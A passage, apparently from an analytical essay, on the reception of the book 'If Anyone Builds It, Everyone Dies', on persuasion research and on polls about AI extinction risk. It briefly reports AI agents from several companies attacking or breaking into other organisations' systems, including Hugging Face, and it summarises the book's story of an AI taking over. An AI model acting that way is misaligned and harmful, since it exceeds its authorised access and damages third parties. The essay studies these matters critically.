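| Max Tegmark, physicist | Companies are in "a suicide race" | The most important of the decade |
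| Stephen Fry, actor and writer | Humanity is sleepwalking into disaster | The most important he has read for years |
| Ben Bernanke, economist | Advanced AI "could pose" existential risks | Clear, compelling and recommended |
| Suzanne Spaulding, security official | The issue is "incredibly serious" | Fascinating, whether or not readers agree |
| Bruce Schneier, security expert | AI has "very real risks" | Sober, and useful to sceptics and believers |
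| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | AI's emerging risks "could drastically transform the world" | A thought-provoking scenario |

Tegmark and Fry used the strongest language. Tegmark had been worried about AI for years and had helped found the Future of Life Institute. Fry is a gifted writer with no special knowledge of AI. Bengio knows far more about AI than Fry and has put the risk of catastrophe at about 20%, yet his endorsement is one of the most restrained. Strong language is therefore a poor guide to an endorser's expertise or concern. A scientist may choose mild words out of habit, or because he is much less certain than the authors.

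Bernanke's wording is also careful, since someone who puts the risk at 2% could truthfully write that AI "could pose" existential risks. His support is still informative because he had no reputation as an AI campaigner and little to gain from recommending the book.

### What did Schneier mean by "very real risks"?

Schneier's endorsement surprised people who had followed his writing. In May 2023 he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction, but soon afterwards he wrote on his blog that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought the risk was similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, worth taking seriously but "not something to panic over". That October, *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on his blog Schneier on Security, sorted the participants in the debate into camps, including "the doomsayers". The essay urged readers to look for the ideologies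 behind warnings about AI, and asked whether anyone should listen to wealthy futurists who play down climate change because they are already planning colonies on Mars.

One reader of MIRI's announcement would have described Schneier as scornful of fears about extinction and misaligned AI. He more often writes about what people might do with AI, such as producing propaganda or exploiting loopholes in the law. These also count as "very real risks of AI", so he could have endorsed the book without changing his mind. He may have become more worried about extinction since 2023, but his two sentences about the book don't show that. He wrote that "both skeptics and believers" need to understand its arguments, but did not say which he was.

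In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, Richard Korzekwa, who helped to launch the book, used Schneier and Bernanke as examples of serious people who "don't buy all the arguments" but agree that nobody can ignore the issue. A reader who saw only Schneier's name under the title would get a less accurate idea of his view.

### Good prose, bad argument, or the reverse

Reviewers were divided over both the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the quality of its writing. Wikipedia's article on the book summarises reviews from most of the major newspapers and magazines. The table includes five of those reviews, plus one from Transformer.

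| Reviewer | On the writing | On the thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Whipple, The Times | Compelling, at times like a thriller | Credible, though he hopes it is wrong |
| Ian Leslie, The Observer | "A lot of fun" | Not convinced |
| Jacob Aron, New Scientist | Extremely readable | "Fatally flawed" |
| Gary Marcus, The Times Literary Supplement | Thoughtful and entertaining | Worrying, but far less than the authors claim |
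| Shakeel Hashim, Transformer | A chore to read | Agrees with the message |
| Adam Becker, The Atlantic | Rambling and condescending | "Just wrong" |

A reader who saw only "extremely readable" on a cover could mistake New Scientist for a supporter. A publication's name can also mislead. Penguin advertises the book as a New Statesman book of the year, but the magazine had published a hostile review, *The guru of the AI apocalypse* (Watkins, 2025), which concluded that the book was "not a serious book". The Spectator ran an article urging people to consider the book's arguments while they still can, but also a review, *The end is nigh*, that called it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and poor geopolitics.

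The harshest major review, by Stephen Marche in The New York Times, compared the book to a Scientology manual. Marche also complained that the book did not define "intelligence" or "superintelligence". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that it defines both in the first twenty pages. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, thought the only thing that mattered about a claim this serious was whether it was correct.

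*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives examples of disasters that people had played down, such as leaded petrol and Chernobyl. In his Guardian review of the book, Shariatmadari (2025) answered that many predicted disasters never happened, and that Yudkowsky, one of its authors, had once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010. But he added that someone can be "a serial doom-monger, and still be right". Yudkowsky's failed prediction is a good reason not to accept this one on his authority, but it does not show where the new argument goes wrong.

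### Does the argument need a sudden leap?

Clara Collier, the editor of Asterisk magazine, is herself worried about superintelligence but wrote one of the most detailed criticisms of the book. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* maintains that humanity "only gets one shot at the real test". Collier objects, in *More Was Possible*, that this depends on a fast takeoff, in which AI jumps rapidly from below human ability to far above it. If AI improves gradually, she argues, researchers can learn from systems that resemble the dangerous one and will have more than one chance. Yet the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences in its introduction. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her essay that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff.

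MIRI researcher Max Harms gave a longer answer in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He notes that in the book's disaster story, the AI can't improve itself much until after people have lost control. He compares the problem to an asteroid that humanity can try to deflect only once. Engineers may already know a great deal about spacecraft, but everyone dies if they miss.

Harms is right that a failure could be irreversible even after slow progress. But practice can still help, just as a surgeon with only one chance to treat a patient does better after practising on similar cases. Harms thinks studying weaker AI systems is useful but insufficient, while Collier expects more from it. Christiano and Yudkowsky had the same disagreement in 2022, and the book did not resolve it.

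Collier also complains that Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion around 2006, when he expected programmers to write an AI's goals by hand. The book now presents the opposite fact, that developers "grow" AI through training without understanding the result, as a reason for alarm. Mowshowitz, who reviewed the book favourably, replies that the conclusion still holds even though AI has changed. He may be right, since both methods could fail. But in that case, facts about present systems would support the conclusion less than the book's early chapters suggest.

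In *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Mowshowitz discusses a review by Marcus, who agreed that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that governments should be more concerned. Marcus rejected the claims that any AI smarter than people would inevitably try to eliminate them and that people could do nothing to stop it. He also thought the disaster story depended on too many unlikely events in a row. Mowshowitz answers that the AI in the story has fallback plans, so it doesn't need every step to succeed.

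Some of the book's defenders argue for a more modest claim than its title. Mowshowitz writes in *Book Review* that he would insert "probably" before "dies" in the title. The philosopher William MacAskill criticised the authors' comparisons with evolution and their call for a worldwide halt. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argued that a race to superintelligence would still carry at least a 10% chance of ruin, because nobody can be more than 90% confident that it would go well. MacAskill responded that the authors don't make so modest a claim, in the book or elsewhere. He was right about the book, but a 10% chance of human extinction would still be a strong reason for caution.

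Other critics wanted evidence instead of analogies. Becker thought the authors were earnest but had not made a scientific case. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called the book the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI doom and made a similar complaint. They were also defending their own work, which their critics say will destroy the world.

Yudkowsky and Soares's policy proposals persuaded fewer people than their warning did. They want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. Collier reports that more mainstream AI safety organisations think these limits are impossible to implement and would "tank the global economy" if they were implemented. Harms replies that eight such chips cost over $200,000, so most people would never notice the limit, and that everyone could keep using existing AI. The Spectator's reviewer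 was more worried that the threat of military strikes on countries that broke the rules might start a nuclear war.

Many people who doubted the thesis or the remedy recommended the book anyway. The journalist Matthew Yglesias did not find the solutions credible, or the claim that the odds of survival are zero, but he agreed that releasing a true superintelligence with today's knowledge would be extremely dangerous. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, was not persuaded of the thesis and advised readers to skip the last part, but wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he would "happily recommend the book to a lay audience". If the cover had quoted only that recommendation, readers could not have known about his reservations. Scott Alexander, one of the 29 endorsers, describes himself in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* as uncertain and confused about AI safety.

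### How well did it sell?

The book appeared on The New York Times bestseller lists of 5 October 2025 for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-books. Soon after publication it reached eighth among nonfiction titles on Apple Books, and second in Britain. These ranks show that it sold well compared with other books that week, but not how many copies people bought or read.

MIRI had campaigned hard for that first week, asking supporters to order early, buy a few copies as Christmas presents and post reviews on Amazon and Goodreads, though it told them not to buy copies merely to inflate the figures. The early average ratings, 4.8 out of 5 on Amazon and 4.3 on Goodreads, therefore partly reflect the opinions of people who already supported the authors. MIRI (2025) called the launch a success in a newsletter that December and listed admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve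 Bannon. It also used the newsletter to ask donors to help raise $6 million, so it had a financial reason to emphasise the book's popularity.

### A mathematician who expected worse

The political scientist Karpf read the book despite Becker's scathing review. In *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he agreed that the book deserved such a review.

Timothy Gowers, a British Fields medallist, had the opposite experience. He had long worried more about climate change than about AI. After his fellow medallist Jacob Tsimerman founded an institute for mathematical work on AI safety, Gowers joined its scientific advisory panel, partly because he didn't know how worried he ought to be. He had avoided the book for fear that it might give him unwanted moral duties, but then the mathematician Jessica Wang gave him a copy at a conference dinner. In *How worried should we be about extinction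 risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) writes that he finished it within 24 hours and found it "better than I had expected", partly because reviews had lowered his expectations.

Gowers is only one reader, and by then he had already decided to think harder about the risk. He had also learned more about the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened after most of the reviews appeared. The book exceeded his low expectations, but he does not say that it convinced him. He found it useful for organising his thoughts, and remained "far too uncertain" to try to persuade anyone of a particular view. He did change his opinion of his own earlier objections. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which he mainly argued that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. The recording never appeared, and Gowers now suspects that his arguments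 were too elementary to interest Yudkowsky.

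## Do endorsements and expert warnings change what people believe?

Hostile reviews probably helped Gowers to like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Publishers who collect endorsements hope for a simpler effect, that a respected name will persuade people to take a book seriously. An endorsement may get people to notice a book or a warning, buy the book, believe its claims, or support acting on them. Evidence about one of these effects doesn't settle the others, because someone can buy a book without reading it, or accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a law to slow it down.

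No published experiment appears to have tested whether endorsements of a book change what readers believe about AI risk. Researchers could easily test this by showing people the same book summary with praise from Bengio, praise from Fry or no praise, then asking how likely they think extinction is. The available evidence is indirect and comes from experiments on other messages about AI, other scientific subjects and ordinary products.

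### The same message from a scientist or a journalist

The closest experiment is about AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) randomly divided 2,142 Americans into five groups. Four groups read a short text from either a scientist or a journalist, which either praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using so much. The fifth group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100, and the fifth group averaged 8.5.

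| Change compared with reading nothing | From a scientist | From a journalist |
|---|---|---|
| Text about energy savings | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Text about energy use | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content of the text had a large effect, much larger than the messenger's. The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes that Brodeur and colleagues measured, which was how much people wanted a fridge with AI in it. Chance alone produces about one such result in every twenty comparisons, so this one probably means little.

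The messenger may still matter more in other cases. The journalist was reporting scientists' findings, so both versions had some scientific authority, and neither messenger was famous or obviously disreputable. People also can't yet check a claim about superintelligence the way they can measure a data centre's electricity use, so they have more reason to consider who is making it.

In the same experiment, beliefs shifted much more than support for action. The text about energy use lowered people's opinion of AI's environmental effect by 29 points but raised their support for stricter regulation of AI companies by only about 5 points, on a scale of the same length.

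### What a warning does to the people who read it

Other researchers have tested warnings about catastrophe without varying who delivers them. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes how people see it, and found little effect. For comparison, they had a separate group read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The 97 people in this group's final sample became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing could make it safe.

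The evidence that opinions about society changed was overwhelming, with the answers about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they had stayed the same. That figure measures how sure we can be that opinions moved, not how far they moved. The result was inconclusive as to whether opinions changed on the question closest to existential risk, which was whether people might lose control of AI. Hou and colleagues asked about this with different statements before and after the reading, which may have hidden a modest change.

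An earlier study came closer to testing the effect of famous messengers. Alexia Georgiadis of the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, showed news articles and videos to 500 people in the United States and the Netherlands. According to *Paper Summary*, a 2023 post about the study, participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised it by 4.8 percentage points more than articles did.

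The two videos featured Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, while the articles came from outlets such as Vox and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Georgiadis's design therefore can't show whether famous people are more persuasive than journalists or video is more persuasive than print. It also had no control group, and people who see a warning between two identical questions may guess that the researcher expects a higher second answer.

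In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna reports a study with a stronger design, from a master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read either no article or one of three articles about AI risk: one that was frightening, one that emphasised promising ways to reduce the danger, and one that moved from fear to hope. The frightening article raised perceptions of existential risk most. Among its readers, 9% called the risk "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group.

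Readers also found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset its effect. If books have the same effect, a blunt title may worry some people and make others doubt the authors. MIRI's supporters hoped that respected endorsers would remove this doubt, but Johanna did not test whether they would. She used only one article for each tone, so some other difference between the texts may explain the results. She also warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

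All three of Johanna's articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them could have been due to chance. The frightening one increased support for a six-month pause the most. Campaigners tested messages on 1,063 people for *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) and found that existential risk was the weakest of their themes for mobilising them. They recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. A theme can therefore raise concern without being the best way to get people to act.

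Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field gave AI specialists short texts, including some by Russell, the software pioneer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. None clearly changed the specialists' views. Because each author's text was different, even a clear change would not have shown whether the name or the argument caused it.

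### Oppenheimer or *Pravda*

Psychologists have studied this problem for much longer with other subjects. They use the term "source credibility" for how expert and trustworthy an audience thinks a speaker is. In *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave university students articles on four current topics, including whether anyone could soon build an atomic submarine. Different groups read the same text credited to different sources. For example, some students saw the submarine article credited to the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, and others saw it credited to the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

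Immediately after reading the article, a net 23% of students had moved towards its position when the source was credible, compared with about 7% when it wasn't. Both groups learned the facts equally well, so the source affected what they accepted rather than what they understood. This is the best-known evidence that the same words can be more persuasive when they are attributed to a more credible source.

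After four weeks, the source's credibility no longer made any difference, according to Macmillan's *The Sleeper Effect*, a textbook summary. Students who had read a trusted source had moved back towards their original views. Those who had read a distrusted one had moved towards the article's view, perhaps because they remembered the argument but forgot where it came from. Psychologists named this delayed gain the sleeper effect.

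In *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, Gillig and Greenwald (1974) found no delayed gain in seven experiments with 656 people. But trusted sources did lose some influence over time when people were unprepared to argue against the message. Someone who picks up a book on AI because a Nobel laureate praised it may likewise be less influenced by the endorsement a month later, when an argument they remember from the book may matter more.

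*Source effects in communication and persuasion research*, a later meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier ones), found that differences between sources explained an average of 9% of the variation in how people responded. If half of an audience hears a message from the better source and the other half hears it from the worse one, a 9% effect means that the average person in the first half is more persuaded than almost three quarters of the second half.

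However, the average leaves out studies that reported no significant findings, including any in which the messenger made no difference, so 9% is probably too high for a typical message. Including the experiment on AI and the environment would have added almost nothing to the average.

### Telling people that scientists agree

A statement signed by hundreds of experts suggests that experts agree, and many people reasonably treat agreement as better evidence than a single opinion, such as one person's line of praise. Most research on messages about expert agreement concerns climate change, where communicators often say that 97% of climate scientists agree that human activity is the cause.

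*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested a message about this consensus in a sample of 10,527 people. The message substantially corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement, by about half a standard deviation. It increased their belief in climate change only slightly and did not directly increase support for public action. A second version, which added that scientists consider climate change a crisis, was no more effective.

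Defenders of these messages expect them to influence policy views indirectly. In *The Gateway Belief Model*, a replication with 6,301 Americans, learning about the climate consensus changed how much agreement people saw among scientists. This changed their own attitudes, which predicted changes in their support for public action. Critics can object that the researchers randomly assigned the message but not the attitudes, so something else could be making people both more worried and more supportive of climate policy.

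The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a message's effect shrinks at each step from perceived agreement to belief to support for action. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a message raises perceived agreement by 0.5 standard deviations, each standard deviation of perceived agreement raises belief by 0.2, and each standard deviation of belief raises support for action by 0.4. The message then raises support by 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.04 standard deviations. The 27-country study could miss a real effect of that size, because its main result had a margin of error of about 0.05. Such an effect would also be too small to matter much unless the message reached millions of people.

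*Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* reports that telling people 97% of scientists agree reduces misperceptions, even if every answer at or near 97% is treated as repetition of the message. Some critics suspect that people just repeat the figure they have read when a researcher asks how many scientists agree. But people who answered exactly 97% also changed their own beliefs slightly more than people who gave other figures, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were only repeating it.

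Consensus messages can also affect opinions about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which people who were told that scientists agree about AI's benefits perceived more agreement. This made them more hopeful and gave them more favourable beliefs, which in turn increased support for AI research. The effects were again indirect, and they concerned AI that helps society.

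Experts have no similar agreement on existential risk that a campaigner could report. A campaigner could honestly report ESPAI's results instead, but nobody seems to have tested such a message, and it might not alarm people. Before seeing any warning, Georgiadis's participants put the chance of extinction at 13.5% on average, well above the researchers' median of 5%, so some of them might have found the typical researcher's answer reassuring.

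### Buying a book and believing it

Marketing researchers have the most evidence about famous endorsers. Barari, Eisend and Jain combined 135 experimental studies in *A Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Social Media Influencers* (2025) and found that influencers affect both how much people engage with a brand and whether they buy from it. Han and Balabanis drew on 53 studies in *Meta‐analysis of social media influencer impact* (2023) and stressed the importance of influencers' credibility, trustworthiness and perceived expertise.

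In a 2017 meta-analysis of 46 studies, Knoll and Matthes found that celebrity endorsements can strongly help or harm a product, depending partly on how well the celebrity suits it. Quality seals and awards worked better than celebrities. If this applies to books on AI risk, an endorsement from a retired general or a security expert may help more than one from an actor, at least with readers who notice the difference.

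The success of celebrity endorsements in marketing is weak evidence that a celebrity could persuade people that AI has a substantial chance of ending humanity. A person who buys running shoes because an athlete recommends them doesn't have to accept any disputed claim about the world, and the purchase is cheap and easy to reverse.

Studies of book reviews have the advantage of using real sales. Chevalier and Mayzlin (2006) compared the same books on Amazon's and Barnes & Noble's sites. When a book's reader reviews improved on one site, its sales there rose relative to the other site. The book's quality was the same on both, so quality alone can't explain the difference. One-star reviews affected sales more than five-star reviews did.

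A 2010 study by Berger, Sorensen and Rasmussen found that bad reviews in The New York Times reduced sales of novels by well-known authors by about 15%, but increased sales of novels by little-known authors by about 45%. The likely reason is that the reviews made more people aware of obscure books. In a related experiment, the damage from a bad review of an unknown book faded with time, as if people remembered the title but forgot the criticism.

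Yudkowsky and Soares were famous only among people who follow AI, so the harsh review of their book in The New York Times may have sold some copies. No one has measured this, and the 2010 results concern fiction. A review can also attract readers who, like Karpf, end up agreeing with the reviewer, so a book can gain readers without gaining supporters.

### An hour at Harvard

One study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, has measured opinions before and after people heard the book's argument from its co-author Soares. He spoke at Harvard in March 2026 for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and others, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares published the results together.

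About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered matching surveys before and after. Each chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the study summarises as a rise from 50% to 70%.

The median rose by 20 percentage points, which makes the change look bigger than it was. It rose that much because the middle person in the audience crossed from one 20-point-wide range into the next. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times.

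People who already knew the arguments moved least. The table leaves out the only person who had heard nothing about them before.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Mean change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

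This pattern could mean that the arguments were new to the newcomers but not to the others. It could also mean that people with weak opinions are easier to sway in either direction, in which case a talk by an articulate sceptic might have moved the newcomers just as far down. The fall among experts comes from two people, which is too few to interpret.

The lack of a control group is less damaging here than in a study that lasts for months. Little else could have changed people's minds during the hour or so between the surveys, so the event probably caused most of the change in their answers. Good arguments may have persuaded them, but people who have just listened to a speaker may also feel they ought to agree, even when they answer anonymously. Answering a question for the second time can also change the answer. Kestin and Soares could have separated these effects by giving the same surveys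 to people who attended a different talk, or who heard a critic of the book first.

Selection also prevents anyone from applying the result to the public, because people who consider the idea absurd probably didn't attend. Some attendees who were unimpressed may also have left early, since 40 of the 129 people who completed the first survey have no matching second one. Selection can't explain why individuals changed their answers, though, because the study compares each person's first and second answers.

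Support for action had little room to grow, because 93% of the audience already agreed before the talk with the Center for AI Safety's statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards 96% agreed, but the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%. People also became somewhat more confident in their estimates. The second survey came immediately after the event, so it is not known whether these changes lasted.

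### Do extinction warnings distract people from present harms?

If warnings about extinction do change opinions, they may also distract people from AI's immediate harms, as Gebru and other critics fear. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and the rest British. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's threat to humanity, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of The New York Times.

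Headlines about extinction raised people's rating of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The effects were modest, but people had read only a few sentences.

The same headlines did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In the first experiment, people who read about extinction rated AI as 0.18 points more capable of causing such harms. One result in the second experiment supported the critics, because people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have less serious effects, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of significance after adjusting for the number of hypotheses tested, and it disappeared when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the question with 4,800 new participants. In every group, people considered immediate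 harms more likely than existential ones.

These experiments are good evidence that people don't have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers, but weaker evidence about institutions. Someone filling in a questionnaire can give high ratings to both extinction and bias, but a newspaper has one front page and a parliament has limited time. Gebru's complaint is partly about where money and political attention go, which a survey of individual opinions can't measure.

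### Did the warnings of September 2026 change public opinion?

The resignations, posts and essays of September 2026 reached far more people than any experiment has. Pollsters were active in the same weeks, but their results may not show whether the warnings had an effect. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects the exact wording of five national polls, one from January and four from after the warnings began.

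| Poll in 2026 | Dates | What the pollster asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | The speed at which "the use of" AI is moving | 59% too quickly |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | What AI companies should do about the speed of research and development | 55% slow down or stop |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | Whether companies should slow down or stop until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful AI | 77% slow down or stop |
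| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | Whether AI technology is developing too fast | 64% too fast |
| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | Whether AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly | 71% too quickly |

The 59% in January and the 71% in October do not show a rise of 12 percentage points, because the two polls asked registered voters different questions. Fox News asked about the use of AI, which might suggest chatbots in schools and offices, while The Economist's pollster asked about AI's advance. None of the four later polls repeats the January wording, so none of them can show a change since then.

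The later polls show how much wording can matter. They took place within three weeks of one another, yet their results range from 55% to 77%, a wider gap than the apparent rise since January. Quinnipiac's question mentioned evaluating safety, which gives people a reason to want a delay, and 30% chose to stop development. In the CBS News poll, which asked only about speed, 12% did.

Even identical wording does not make two polls fully comparable. Kestin and Soares note that in a 2023 YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, 70% of American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement in Rethink Priorities' survey of the American public that same year. The two polls may have reached different kinds of people or offered different answer options. The safest comparison is between polls by the same organisation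 that use the same question and method.

Rethink Priorities also asked people who disagreed with the statement why they did. Only 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, and many said other threats were more urgent. Disagreement with the statement is therefore a poor measure of how many people doubt the danger.

Even if a pollster had asked the same question in August and October and found a large rise, that would not show that expert warnings had caused it. Hendrix notes that in the preceding months AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems. Those incidents could have made both the public and the experts who issued the warnings more worried. Politicians were also arguing about AI in a midterm campaign, and President Trump's rejection of a slowdown may have pushed some voters towards caution and others away from it. Because all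 of this happened at once and no comparable country or group missed the news, pollsters could not isolate the effect of a post by Hubinger or an essay by Amodei.

The polls are more useful for describing opinion after the warnings. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, with similar support in both parties. The poll used a panel recruited at random from the population, so it is more reliable than a poll of volunteers. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Neither result shows how likely people think extinction is.

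The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults. In the poll, 17% called it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Those words are hard to convert into probabilities, since one person's moderate risk may be 5% and another's 40%. More people favoured pausing AI development (48%) than continuing it (31%).

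In Public First's poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important. Hovland and Weiss's students were less persuaded by sources they distrusted, so suspicion of the leaders' motives may have weakened their warnings. People's views on AI could also affect whom they trust, because those who already fear it have less reason to suspect anyone who agrees with them.

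## How much should a survey result or an endorsement change a reader's mind?

Experiments on persuasion can't show a reader whom to believe, because audiences sometimes misjudge which speakers are right. In *Experts*, the philosopher Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The layperson doesn't know the correct answer, so can't check the experts' answers against it. But Goldman thought a layperson could still examine five things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

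### Judging experts without being one

Outsiders can easily check some of an expert's statements but can't assess others. Specialists disagree about whether an AI that behaves well in training will still do so once it is far more capable than its trainers, and an outsider isn't equipped to judge who is right. Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also disagreed about whether it defines "superintelligence", but anyone with a copy can check.

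An outsider who can't judge two experts' rebuttals can also notice when one keeps rebutting the other's points and gets no rebuttals in return. Goldman considers this some evidence of greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth answers may show only practice in debating. This test doesn't settle much about AI risk, because both sides have answered each other at length.

Credentials are a form of agreement too, since they show that established experts think someone has mastered the methods of a field. They are weaker evidence of that person's judgment on questions outside the field. A prize for work on neural networks is a good reason to trust someone about how developers train AI, but a weaker one to trust them about how governments would respond to a rogue system. None of the 111 AI specialists in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* was unfamiliar with machine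 learning algorithms, but a third had at most heard of the AI alignment problem. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about practical machine learning.

Goldman illustrates the effect of financial interests with a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies paid for by nonprofit organisations, but in only 5% of those paid for by drug companies. A reader should therefore give much more weight to a company-funded study when its conclusion is unfavourable. Warnings from AI companies are likewise most informative when they could hurt the company. Goldman worries more about a bias that a whole field shares, because outsiders will mistake it for independent agreement. AI safety groups raise money to reduce a danger, and people who build AI benefit if the public thinks it is safe, so either community could have such a bias.

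Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Only a specialist can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the prediction was right. An outsider can therefore recognise experts by finding people whose predictions are repeatedly right. Forecasts of AI's abilities can earn trust in this way, but forecasts of extinction can't. In the XPT, people's accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

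### What is one endorsement worth?

An endorsement is evidence for a claim only if the endorser would be more likely to give it when the claim is true than when it is false. The likelihood ratio measures this difference as the probability of the endorsement if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a reader gives a book's central claim a 30% chance of being sound, and a cautious economist has a 10% chance of endorsing the book if the claim is sound and a 4% chance if it isn't. (These numbers, and those in the examples that follow, are invented.) The likelihood ratio is 10 / 4, or 2.5. Out of 1,000 such books, the economist would endorse 30 of the 300 sound ones and 28 of the 700 unsound ones. Of the 58 endorsed books, 30 are sound, so an endorsement should raise the reader's estimate from 30% to about 52%.

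The same calculation gives very different results for other endorsers.

| Endorser | Chance of endorsing if sound | Chance of endorsing if unsound | Likelihood ratio | Reader moves from 30% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious economist | 10% | 4% | 2.5 | 52% |
| Friend of the authors | 80% | 70% | 1.1 | 33% |
| Well-known sceptic | 2% | 0.2% | 10 | 81% |

The calculation doesn't include fame, which matters only if famous people are better at telling sound claims from unsound ones, or more careful about what they praise. A missing endorsement from the economist should lower the reader's estimate only from 30% to 29%, because the economist would ignore 90% of sound books and 96% of unsound ones.

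The strength of the evidence also depends on which claim the reader is assessing. Ben Bernanke's careful endorsement of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is fairly good evidence that he takes the subject seriously, but much weaker evidence that the book's thesis is true.

Survey respondents give probabilities rather than endorsements, so a reader needs a different calculation. One simple approach is to average the reader's estimate with the researchers', giving each a weight. A reader who puts the risk at 1%, learns that the typical researcher says 5%, and gives that answer 40% of the weight would move to 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.6%. The weight should depend on how much the researchers know about the question that the reader doesn't. It shouldn't rise in proportion to the number of respondents, because a larger sample doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

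### Twenty endorsements from how many requests?

A publisher prints the endorsements it receives and leaves out the refusals. Suppose 10% of people like the cautious economist would endorse a book if its claim is sound, and 4% would if it is unsound. The publisher can then expect 20 endorsements from 200 requests in the first case and from 500 in the second, and the cover would look the same in both.

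The weight of 20 endorsements depends on how many people declined to give one. A reader who ignored the refusals and treated each name as separate evidence would multiply together twenty factors of 2.5 and get a likelihood ratio of about 91 million, enough to make almost anyone certain. If the publisher had made 200 requests, and everyone had decided independently, the ratio would be about 800 to 1 in favour of the claim. With 500 requests, it would be about 300,000 to 1 against the claim, because each refusal is very weak evidence but 480 of them together outweigh 20 endorsements.

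Real endorsers don't decide so independently, and nobody knows how likely they are to endorse a book, so readers shouldn't try to calculate such ratios for a real one. The example shows only that readers can't distinguish the two cases from a list of names without knowing how many people were asked. A publisher could keep asking people until 20 agreed, whatever the quality of the book.

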